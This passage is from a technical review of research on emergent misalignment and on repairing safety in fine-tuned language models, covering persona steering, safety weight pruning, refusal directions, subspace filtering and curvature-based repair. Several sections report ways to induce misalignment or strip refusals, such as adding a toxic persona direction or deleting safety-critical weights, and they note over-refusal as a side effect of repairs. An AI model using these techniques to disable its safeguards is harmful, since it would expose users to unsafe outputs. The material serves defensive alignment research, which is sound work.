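1. They ran 44 test prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
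2. They kept the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o with each one.
3. They adjusted the strength for the strongest candidates so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

Of the ten features, the one they call the toxic persona feature controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the training data. Its activation sometimes signalled misalignment before the team's usual test, which samples and grades answers, detected any.

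OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation had fallen. Many of the most useful ones relate to giving explanations and advice. The feature that had fallen furthest, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona, is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherence below 1%. Every other feature that re-aligned the models made them less coherent.

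Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore seems to both strengthen a harmful persona and weaken the ordinary assistant persona. A repair can work on either, and restoring the assistant persona had few side effects on coherence. The recovery is much larger than Herbster and colleagues achieved with honesty, or than the 36% reduction Nadaf got by removing a persona subspace at run time.

The comparison is rough because the models and graders differ, and OpenAI's grader counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of steering on the same 44 prompts they had used to pick the best features from 1,000 candidates. The chosen features therefore probably look somewhat better than they would on new prompts.

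### A test in both directions

A feature that rises during fine-tuning may accompany misalignment without causing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, therefore keep a feature only if steering the original model with it induces misalignment and steering the misaligned model in the opposite direction repairs the misalignment.

They applied the tests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training it on bad financial advice. For each feature that passed, they tried a range of strengths and recorded the largest effect achieved while incoherent answers stayed within a fixed limit, such as 10%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets the same limit for open-weight models, including Gemma 2 9B. Without a limit, a direction that turned a model's answers into gibberish could appear to repair it, because a grader would not count gibberish as misaligned.

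To prevent misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected 20 features and repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty whenever one of them moved in the harmful direction. On prompts they had not used for selection, misaligned answers fell from 40% to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A much stronger penalty cut them to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. The same 20 features also worked when the training data was about health, law, careers and other subjects. Penalizing random features, or those that had risen most, gave partial protection at best, so the two tests seem to identify features that matter. For a similar effect on the trained task, penalizing the selected features during training reduced misalignment more than steering the finished models did.

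However, requiring a feature to pass both tests may be too strict for repair. Many of the features that best re-aligned OpenAI's models could do little to misalign the original model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's procedure would probably discard these features, even though repair doesn't require a feature that can also cause misalignment.

Longer training runs in the same study also point to a weakness of steering with a fixed set of directions. After several passes through the data, misalignment returned despite the penalty. A new search then found other features in the same layer that could control the misalignment. A wrapper that corrects only the first set might fail to correct a model trained this way.

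Replacing the entire activation vector avoids this problem. For each word the relapsed model generated, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced its layer 20 activations with the original model's. This eliminated misalignment without increasing incoherence or refusals. But it requires running both models at once and discards whatever the first 20 layers had learned, so it's more useful for locating the problem than for fixing a product.

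### Steering compared with more training

Gulati and Raval compared steering with further training on Gemma3-4B, which accepts both images and text. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 1,500 pictures of faces, each paired with a question and a racist answer, and then asked it 250 ordinary questions about unrelated images. A second model graded three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst grade. The scores below measure how severe the misalignment was, not the share of answers that were misaligned.

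| Version of Gemma3-4B | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 70.7 |
| Retrained on harmless data | 40.8 |
| Steered at layer 20, $\alpha = 1.1$ | 55.3 |
| Steered at layer 20, $\alpha = 1.7$ | 50.4 |
| Steered at layer 25, $\alpha = 1.1$ | 55.3 |
| Steered at layer 25, $\alpha = 1.7$ | 69.1 |

The retraining used about 2,000 harmless examples on a different subject, to simulate an owner who doesn't know what caused the damage. It reversed 43% of the increase, while the best steering reversed 29%. Results for retraining vary a lot between studies. Using only 200 harmless examples, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment in a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. The 43% result was based on the worst of three answers, which makes full recovery harder to achieve, but the two studies also used different models and harmful data, so the reason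 for the gap is unclear.

Steering at the two layers, 20 and 25, gave the same score at a strength of $\alpha = 1.1$. When Gulati and Raval increased the strength to 1.7, layer 20 improved but layer 25 lost nearly all its benefit, which testing only at the lower strength would not have revealed. They suspect that the stronger steering made the answers at layer 25 less coherent.

The researchers had expected steering to work well because ten directions accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's activations. But they calculated that figure from the fine-tuned activations alone, not from the difference between those and the original model's activations, so much of the variation may have nothing to do with misalignment.

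### What weight and activation edits add to each other

An owner doesn't have to choose between editing weights and steering activations. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, combine the two:

1. They train an unaligned copy of the original model, as RESTA does, and compute a harm vector from it.
2. They keep only the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values and subtract a multiple of these from the model they want to repair.
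3. They run about 30 harmful questions through the edited model, once with harmful answers and once with safe ones. The main direction of the differences in activations becomes the steering vector.
4. At every layer and token, they add a multiple of this vector, then rescale the result to the activation's previous length.

The rescaling limits how far steering can distort the activations. For example, adding $(0, 3)$ to $(4, 0)$ gives $(4, 3)$, which has length 5. Rescaling it to the original length of 4 gives $(3.2, 2.4)$, so only the vector's direction has changed.

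The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues introduced. Llama-2-7B-Chat had no further fine-tuning, while the other three models specialize in mathematics or code.

| Model | Unedited | Weight edit only | Activation edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.4% | 24.9% | 23.9% | 11.8% |
| WizardMath | 77.3% | 41.2% | 75.2% | 20.0% |
| LlamaMath | 64.2% | 41.8% | 46.4% | 24.6% |
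| EvolCodeAlpaca | 81.2% | 71.5% | 78.8% | 65.8% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a little under 60% of the successful attacks still worked after either edit alone. If the two edits worked independently, about a third would still work after both, for an attack success rate of 14%. The actual rate was 11.8%, so the edits hardly overlapped.

More surprisingly, steering alone did almost nothing for WizardMath, yet it halved the attack success rate that remained after the weight edit. One possible reason is that Hazra and colleagues computed the steering vector after editing the weights, when the model's activations may have separated safe answers from harmful ones more clearly. The code model improved much less, and two thirds of the attacks still succeeded after both the weight edit and steering.

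The combined method only slightly reduced performance on the intended tasks. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 82.0% to 81.0% for WizardMath and from 25.6% to 24.7% for LlamaMath.

The 42.4% rate of unsafe replies for the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat is suspiciously high. In Qi and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of the same model's replies received the worst grade. Hazra and colleagues counted every reply that GPT-4 judged unsafe, a broader measure, and the two teams may also have presented the prompts differently. The rates are useful for comparing the edits with each other, but not with results from other studies.

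### Running a steered model

Steering requires access to the model's internals every time it runs, and anyone who copies the weights without the steering code gets the unrepaired model.

The simpler forms of steering can go into the checkpoint instead. A fixed vector becomes a constant that the layer always adds. To project out a direction $r$ of length 1, an owner can replace each matrix that writes to the residual stream with

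$$W' = W - r\,r^\top W,$$

so that its output never has a component along $r$. Methods that first check whether a token falls below a threshold can't become a fixed matrix in this way, so they have to remain wrappers.

At least for simple methods, speed is less of an obstacle than Chhabra and colleagues suggest. Herbster and colleagues measured 60.9 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.3-70B without steering and 60.6 to 61.3 with it, a difference within measurement error. They tested one conversation at a time, not the large batches that a busy service would process.

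Tuning takes more effort. Each new model needs its own search for the best layer, which for honesty was 26 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. The results also depend on which tokens are steered. After a malicious prompt had lowered Qwen's honesty score to 31, steering both the prompt and the answer with a fixed vector raised it to 80, but steering the answer alone raised it only to 45.

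Steering can also damage general ability. The unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Honesty steering lowered this to 78.9% with the mirror method, about 69% with a fixed vector and 65.8% with the target method. The target method scored lowest because ordinary exam questions often produced activations below the honesty threshold, so it often corrected tokens that didn't need it.

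Stronger steering does more damage. When Herbster and colleagues steered towards compassion with a large fixed vector, MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Even at a moderate strength, the fixed vector made the model repeat itself more as a conversation went on. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, whereas the share stayed stable with the mirror method.

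A model's owner therefore has to test long conversations, general knowledge and over-refusal as well as the behaviour being corrected. A limit of 10% incoherent answers is reasonable for finding the features that cause misalignment, but few companies would release a chatbot that was incoherent that often.

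## Is safety stored in a separate part of the model?

Most targeted repairs assume that safe behaviour depends on a small, identifiable set of directions or components, so an owner can restore these and leave the rest of the model alone. Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, for example, use the directions in which alignment changed the weights to estimate which later changes are safe. This approach assumes both that a few components strongly influence safety and that they do little else. There is good evidence for the first claim, but researchers disagree about the second, which affects how much a repair should be expected to harm the model's other abilities.

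### Small regions with a large influence

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction to a Gemma model's activations made it refuse to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. But steering along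 any of them had almost the same effect, and refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for safety in the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They scored each weight $w$ by

$$I(w) = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss on a set of answers would change if the weight were zero. They computed one score from refusals and another from ordinary answers, then deleted weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Deleting under 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

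The result depended on protecting the weights needed for ordinary answers. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores without this protection, accuracy fell to about 35%. Protection also mattered when they removed directions instead of individual weights. Suppose the main safety direction is $s = (0.6, 0.8)$ and ordinary answers depend on $u = (1, 0)$. Removing $s$ from the output $(5, 0)$ subtracts $(1.8, 2.4)$ and gives $(3.2, -2.4)$, which changes the part along $u$. Subtracting only the part perpendicular to $u$, $(0, 2.4)$, gives $(5, -2.4)$ and leaves the part along $u$ unchanged. In the real model, removing the most important safety direction from each matrix cut accuracy to 38%. When they protected 96 directions used for ordinary answers, removing six safety directions left accuracy at 58%, yet the model answered 71% of plain harmful prompts. The parts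 most important for safety therefore also matter for general ability, and a separate safety region appears only after excluding the overlap.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to find weights that help produce harmful answers. Deleting these weights, which were 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model), greatly reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that suppress refusal. Weights found using one kind of harm, such as malware, also affected others, such as hate speech. The same method could not isolate factual knowledge, so it doesn't find a separate set of weights for every ability.

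Harmful answers were also easier to separate from general ability after alignment training. Removing them generally reduced general ability more in the pretrained models than in the aligned ones. But the edited models refused more harmless questions about finance, so editing even this tiny set of weights affected related behaviour.

*LSSF* (2026) reports a similar result for safety vectors. Adding only a vector's main directions improved safety with little loss of general ability, while the full safety training had also caused unwanted changes.

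### What survives fine-tuning?

If the structure that supports safe behaviour survives fine-tuning, a small correction might be enough to restore that behaviour. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it survives by comparing three original models with versions fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset. They measured the loss on each example, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability, and correlated the losses before and after fine-tuning. The examples included general instructions, code, medicine and reading comprehension, as well as data from Dolly.

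| Model and training | Correlation on harmful data | Range on the five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 0.99 | −0.47 to 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.86 |
| Llama-2-7B, full | 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.99 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 0.94 | 0.01 to 0.53 |

Bach and colleagues conclude that safety behaviours occupy a distinct region that fine-tuning leaves largely unchanged. They shifted the weights of the original and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B slightly in two directions and compared how the loss curved around each model. After LoRA fine-tuning, the curvature pattern differed by 13% for harmful data and 72% for general instructions.

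However, a high correlation doesn't mean that refusals survived. If three harmful texts have losses of 6, 8 and 10 before training and 5, 7 and 9 afterwards, the correlation is 1, although every text has become more probable. The LoRA version of Llama-3.1 had a correlation of 0.995, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. The models still ranked harmful texts in much the same order, which is weaker evidence for a separate store of safe behaviour.

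### A repair based on curvature

Bach and colleagues' repair tries to make harmful text less probable without making the model much worse at its task:

$$\max_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta_{\text{ft}}) + \varepsilon.$$

They approximate the solution with the step

$$\Delta\theta \propto H_{\text{task}}^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}},$$

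where the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ points in the direction that raises the loss on harmful text fastest, and the Hessian $H_{\text{task}}$ describes how sharply the task loss curves. Multiplying by the inverse of $H_{\text{task}}$ shrinks movement in directions where the task is sensitive.

Suppose a model has two weights, the task loss is at its minimum, and its curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Raising either weight makes harmful text less probable at the same rate, so the gradient is $(1, 1)$. Following it by $(0.1, 0.1)$ raises the harmful loss by 0.2 and the task loss by

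$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(100 \times 0.1^2 + 1 \times 0.1^2\right) = 0.505.$$

The curvature-aware direction is $(0.01, 1)$. A step of about $(0.002, 0.198)$ gives the same gain in harmful loss but raises the task loss by only 0.02.

The exact Hessian is far too large to compute, so the method approximates its inverse from a short history of gradients, using both task data and harmful examples. It updates only the LoRA weights and repeats the process three times. The repair took 18.5 minutes on one GPU for Llama-2 and needed about twice as much memory as ordinary LoRA training. It doesn't use the original weights.

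The table shows results after LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly. Each cell gives the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order.

| Model | Harmful answers | Loss on Dolly (lower is better) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 / 25.5 / 3.0% | 1.9 / 1.2 / 1.3 | 75.2 / 72.4 / 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 / 24.7 / 1.5% | 3.6 / 1.2 / 1.4 | 76.4 / 60.2 / 75.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 / 21.4 / 0.0% | 2.5 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 20.1 / 19.6 / 22.1% |

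The repair reversed at least 93% of the increase in harmful answers and preserved about 86% to 92% of the improvement on Dolly. It was less complete after full fine-tuning, where harmful answers fell from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama-2 and from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1. It also only partly protected against an attack that supplies the first few words of a compliant answer. That attack succeeded 47.4% of the time on the original Llama-3.1, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair. Bach and colleagues report no test of over-refusal.

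Curvature seems to matter. Following the harmful gradient without correcting for curvature raised the loss on harmful text even more, but 24.5% of answers were still harmful, and accuracy on a science exam fell from about 52% to 30.5%. The repair needs only some direction that reduces harmful answers with relatively little effect on the task, so it doesn't require a separate safety region. Bach and colleagues warn that small updates may not work when two objectives depend heavily on the same parameters.

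### Filtering an update through alignment's main directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, make the strongest case against separation. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each matrix, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the original model's and used singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions that account for most of the change. With these as the columns of $U_k$, they split any later weight update into two parts:

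$$\Delta = \underbrace{U_kU_k^\top\Delta}_{\text{inside alignment's main directions}} + \underbrace{(I - U_kU_k^\top)\Delta}_{\text{outside them}}.$$

They trained one copy of each original model on 20,000 math problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each fine-tuning update inside alignment's main directions. As controls, they repeated this with the same number of directions chosen at random from the alignment update, and with directions from a random matrix. Every choice of directions kept about the same share of the fine-tuning update's squared size, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the directions themselves.

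The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the full effect remained when they kept half the directions. Harmfulness is the average grade GPT-4o-mini gave, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the result for alignment's main directions first, then for directions chosen at random from the alignment update.

| Model | Gain in mathematics kept | Rise in harmfulness kept |
|---|---|---|
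| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57 / 43% | 69 / 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 / 27% | 49 / 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 / 0% | 44 / 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52 / 43% | 56 / 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60 / 50% | 52 / 21% |

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions in which alignment changed the weights carried more of both the useful and the harmful learning than random directions did. They conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, whatever the model is learning. This conflicts with Safe LoRA's assumption that the part of an update inside alignment's directions is safer.

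The figures are still consistent with a weaker connection to safety. In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics. But the two scales aren't directly comparable, and in Qwen2.5-7B a single point of accuracy equals 14% of the gain.

Next, they trained the models on math problems mixed with 20% harmful data and tried to remove the harm by deleting the part of the update inside alignment's main directions. Harmfulness and math scores fell together. Deleting these directions reduced math scores faster than deleting random ones, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. Across four filtered versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the models kept 25%, 33%, 58% and 67% of the gain in math, and 21%, 42%, 56% and 69% of the rise in harmfulness. The share of the harmfulness increase removed and the share of the math gain kept therefore added up to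 roughly 100%, as they would if the filter simply scaled both effects down equally.

The trade-off was better for Llama-2-7B, where one filtered version kept 70% of the gain in mathematics and 48% of the rise in harmfulness. But filtering through randomly chosen directions kept 80% of the gain and the same 48% of the rise, so knowing alignment's main directions brought no benefit. A repair that looks selective may work only because it shrinks the update, as averaging does.

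Ponkshe and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. In two of the Qwen models, the filters barely changed general knowledge scores, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%. Filtering one layer at a time did not produce a clean separation in the smallest Qwen model. A Llama model with a different kind of safety training gave similar results.

### Measuring overlap between subspaces

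The filters tested only alignment's own directions, so a safety subspace might exist somewhere else. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main directions of two updates, their overlap is

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)},$$

where $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions. Mode subspace overlap (MSO) is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Two planes in a ten-dimensional space that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, compared with 0.2 expected by chance.

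In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and alignment and harmful training never had the strongest overlap in any layer of any model. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace, because alignment and harmful training should both change such a subspace, in opposite ways, and so overlap strongly. The useful and harmful updates may have overlapped more partly because they came from the same training recipe, while alignment was a longer and different process.

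This measure also considers only which outputs an update changes, not which inputs trigger the change. Take the updates

$$\Delta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.01 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both updates change only the first output, so their overlap is 1. But $\Delta_1$ changes the output for the input $(1, 0)$ and not for $(0, 1)$, while $\Delta_2$ does the reverse. If one input came from harmful prompts and the other from math problems, an owner could undo either update without affecting the other. A high overlap therefore rules out a clean separation by output direction, but the updates may still be separable by input.

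The researchers found no distinct safety subspace in the activations either. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with activations from math problems. But the comparison covers only the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a direction that strongly affects refusal but accounts for little of that variation.

### Shared attention heads in misaligned models

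*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also looked for common components, in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Each layer has 16 attention heads that work separately. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations at a later layer in that direction.

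Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three models. If each top-five list were chosen at random from the 368 candidates, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001. That figure is very easy to exceed, because all three models started from the same weights and some heads may respond strongly to any fine-tuning.

While each model generated answers, the researchers then replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's outputs. The random replacements used the same number of heads in each layer.

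| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sport | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads contribute to misalignment, and coherence did not fall. Swapping the three shared heads' outputs between misaligned models reproduced 59% to 119% of the heads' usual effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, so the models seem to use these heads in similar ways.

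The same heads recur across three harmful fine-tunes, but that doesn't show they are separate from useful abilities. They would be separate if ordinary tasks made little use of them, and the evidence for that is limited. Replacing the heads changed the results on 30 mathematics questions by at most one answer, and it barely affected the preferences of a model trained on good medical advice. The main test used only nine prompts. Restoring only these heads' weights might not repair the model either, since the change may come from earlier layers, as Chhabra and colleagues found for refusal.

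Orgad and colleagues provide more direct evidence of separation. Deleting a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced later misalignment, often even when the weights came from a different subject, but deleting the weights they had linked to harmful compliance did not reduce it. After the first kind of deletion, the models still learned the narrow behaviour in their training data. Repairing one kind of unsafe behaviour may therefore do little to repair another.

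### Do the findings conflict?

A direction that controls refusal can also affect many other things. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute that this reveals a stable subspace used only for safety. They tested only linear subspaces.

The methods that found separation used more information. Wei et al., Orgad et al. and Bach et al. all used examples of both the behaviour they wanted to change and the behaviour they wanted to keep. Ponkshe et al. derived their directions from weight differences alone, as Safe LoRA does. One plausible explanation is that safety and general ability overlap heavily but not completely, and that finding the part that doesn't overlap requires data about both.

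Even if the original model stores safety in a separate region, fine-tuning may do some of its damage outside that region. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and then trained the model on 50 ordinary instructions. With 48% of the weights frozen, 91% of harmful prompts succeeded, the same as with none frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning had created new routes around the old safeguards. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes another explanation, that fine-tuning at first moves the weights perpendicular to the directions that matter for alignment but curves into those directions as training continues.

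### What should a repair cost?

If safety were fully separate, restoring it would reduce other abilities by almost nothing, and editing random components would not help. If it were completely entangled with the fine-tuned task, reversing 60% of the damage to safety would also remove about 60% of the gain on the task.

With partial overlap, the cost depends on how close the two are. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the weight change that improves safety fastest and the one that affects the task most. An owner can avoid the immediate effect on the task by moving only in the part of the safety direction perpendicular to the task direction. But to get the same safety gain, the step must be longer by a factor of

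$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

For $c = 0.8$, the step is 1.7 times as long, and side effects that grow with the square of its length are 2.8 times as large. For $c = 0.99$, the step is about 7 times as long and those side effects are about 50 times as large. A repair can therefore work well despite considerable overlap, but its side effects become large as the overlap approaches 1 or as the owner tries to restore the last of the lost safety.

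If the overlap is partial, an edit should also do more damage in some subjects than in others. Orgad and colleagues' edited models refused more harmless questions about finance, and Joad and colleagues found that every refusal direction also increased over-refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues mainly used school arithmetic, which has little to do with dangerous requests, to measure how much their filters hurt task performance. In a medical or security assistant, the damage is more likely to appear as refusals of legitimate questions about overdoses or software flaws, which an arithmetic benchmark would miss.

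## Does a repair remove the unwanted behaviour or only suppress it?

A repaired model that passes its tests may have lost the unwanted behaviour, or may still show it under conditions the tests didn't cover. The difference matters once the model is released, because users will write prompts that nobody tried and customers may fine-tune the model again.

One way to tell removal from suppression is to measure how much pressure brings the behaviour back. The pressure can be a vector added to the activations, a suggestive prompt or more training. If the edit removed the behaviour, bringing it back should take more pressure than it did before the edit. If the behaviour returns just as easily, the edit only suppressed it. The comparison with the unedited model is essential because enough pressure will make almost any model misbehave.

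Nadaf applied this test to emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. None of the study's three weight edits passed, but the tests were narrower than this makes them sound.

### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

Many repairs look for a harmful direction by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf instead looked for one in the original model, to find out whether fine-tuning strengthens something already there:

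1. The model answered a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It then processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing a writer who gives reckless, harmful guidance and once after a prompt describing a careful, helpful one. The answer's words were identical, so any difference in its activations came from the prompts.
3. Nadaf averaged this difference over the answer's tokens, repeated the process with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code), and kept the four main directions for each field.

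The four fields' subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by $4/5120$, or about 0.0008.

As controls, Nadaf built subspaces for writing style and topic in the same way. The style subspaces overlapped even more across fields (0.801), presumably because formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code. A high overlap across fields therefore doesn't prove that the persona is more than a style. But the directions shared by the persona subspaces overlapped only 0.182 with those shared by the style subspaces and 0.097 with those for topic, so the persona is mostly distinct from both, with some stylistic content.

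The persona directions can also cause misalignment. When Nadaf added them to the original model's activations at layers 18, 24 and 30, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% at a dose of 0.10 to 45.4% at 0.30. At least 98% of the answers were still coherent. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers at these doses.

### Removal during training and afterwards

Removing the persona subspace worked much better during fine-tuning than afterwards. When Nadaf projected it out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace at run time, from a model that had already been fine-tuned, cut misalignment by only 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%).

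The subspace therefore seems necessary for misalignment to form but accounts for only part of it afterwards. The rest may reach the output by other routes, or the run-time correction may be weaker, but the experiment doesn't show which. Honesty steering, a different run-time correction, also gave only a partial recovery.

Prevention also reduced the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach from 90.2% of answers to zero, although Nadaf had required a drop of no more than 5 points. This is hard to interpret because the grader's alignment score determined both results, so anything that made all answers look more aligned would also have lowered the narrow score. Nadaf did not test this model's general ability. The projection may have blocked a harmful persona, or it may have stopped the model from portraying any bad character.

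The protection lasted through a second pass over the training data, unlike the protection from Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on selected features. A projection fixes the component at zero instead of only adding to the loss when the component is nonzero.

Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients stopped the matrices from learning to write along the persona directions, but it barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. Fine-tuning can evidently produce misalignment without writing directly along those directions.

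A small example shows how. Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream represents the persona, and a late layer copies the second coordinate into the first. Fine-tuning changes an earlier matrix by

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1, 0)$, the update $\Delta$ adds 0.5 to the second coordinate, and the late layer then adds 0.5 to the persona coordinate. But the first row of $\Delta$ is zero, so projecting the persona direction out of $\Delta$ leaves it unchanged.

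### Three edits to the weights

All three weight edits built a projection into the weights, as described earlier, to stop the edited matrices from writing along the unwanted directions.

To measure the results, Nadaf compared the probabilities of prepared answers instead of sampling new ones. For each question $q_i$, there is a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length. The margin is the average of

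$$\log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i).$$

A higher margin means misaligned answers have become relatively more likely. The margin is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

Nadaf first used an edit to test whether a general tendency to be misaligned can be separated from the ability to write a bad character on request. Nadaf found a direction for each, subtracted the second from the first and removed the remainder from the weights. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the subtraction left something distinct to remove. But the edit lowered the misalignment margin by only 0.23 nats, and the margin for writing bad characters by 0.46 nats. The difference between these reductions was not statistically reliable, so there was no sign that the edit targeted misalignment in particular.

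Nadaf's second edit subtracted the persona component from the weight updates of three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Fine-tuning had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 nats in each model, and the edit lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15 nats. In two of the models, the narrow behaviour fell by more than the broad misalignment.

This edit failed because the persona component it subtracted made up only about 0.3% of the weight update, and nearly all of the change that caused the misalignment lay elsewhere. If the 0.3% refers to squared entries, it is close to the 0.23% expected by chance from removing 12 of 5,120 possible directions.

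The third edit was the most direct test of removal. Nadaf projected the persona directions out of six matrices in the original model, two in each of layers 18, 24 and 30, then added the persona direction back to the activations at increasing doses. The onset dose was the lowest tested dose that raised the margin by more than 4 nats.

| Model | Direction added | Margin gained per unit of dose | Onset dose |
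|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | Not reached |

The onset dose stayed the same and the margin rose about 21% faster, whereas removing the behaviour would have raised the onset dose or made the margin rise more slowly. The doses were 0.075 apart, so a small shift in onset could have gone unnoticed, but the faster rise is also evidence against removal.

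Nadaf then repeated the original extraction on the edited model to check whether the persona had moved to a new direction. About 97% of the newly extracted direction lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. The edit had changed only 6 of the model's 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, and the other 90 could still write along the persona directions. The edited weights had not changed back, since no training took place.

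### How much the failed edits prove

The third edit had little chance of passing the test. It changed what six matrices add to the residual stream, but the test added the persona direction to the stream directly. The edit would not remove that direction, and the later layers that respond to it were unchanged. The result does show that the model can still respond to the persona direction. Changing the matrices that read from the stream, which none of the three edits did, might work better.

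Only the second edit was a repair in the ordinary sense. Nadaf made the first and third edits to the original model, which had no emergent misalignment, to test whether an edit could remove the model's capacity for it.

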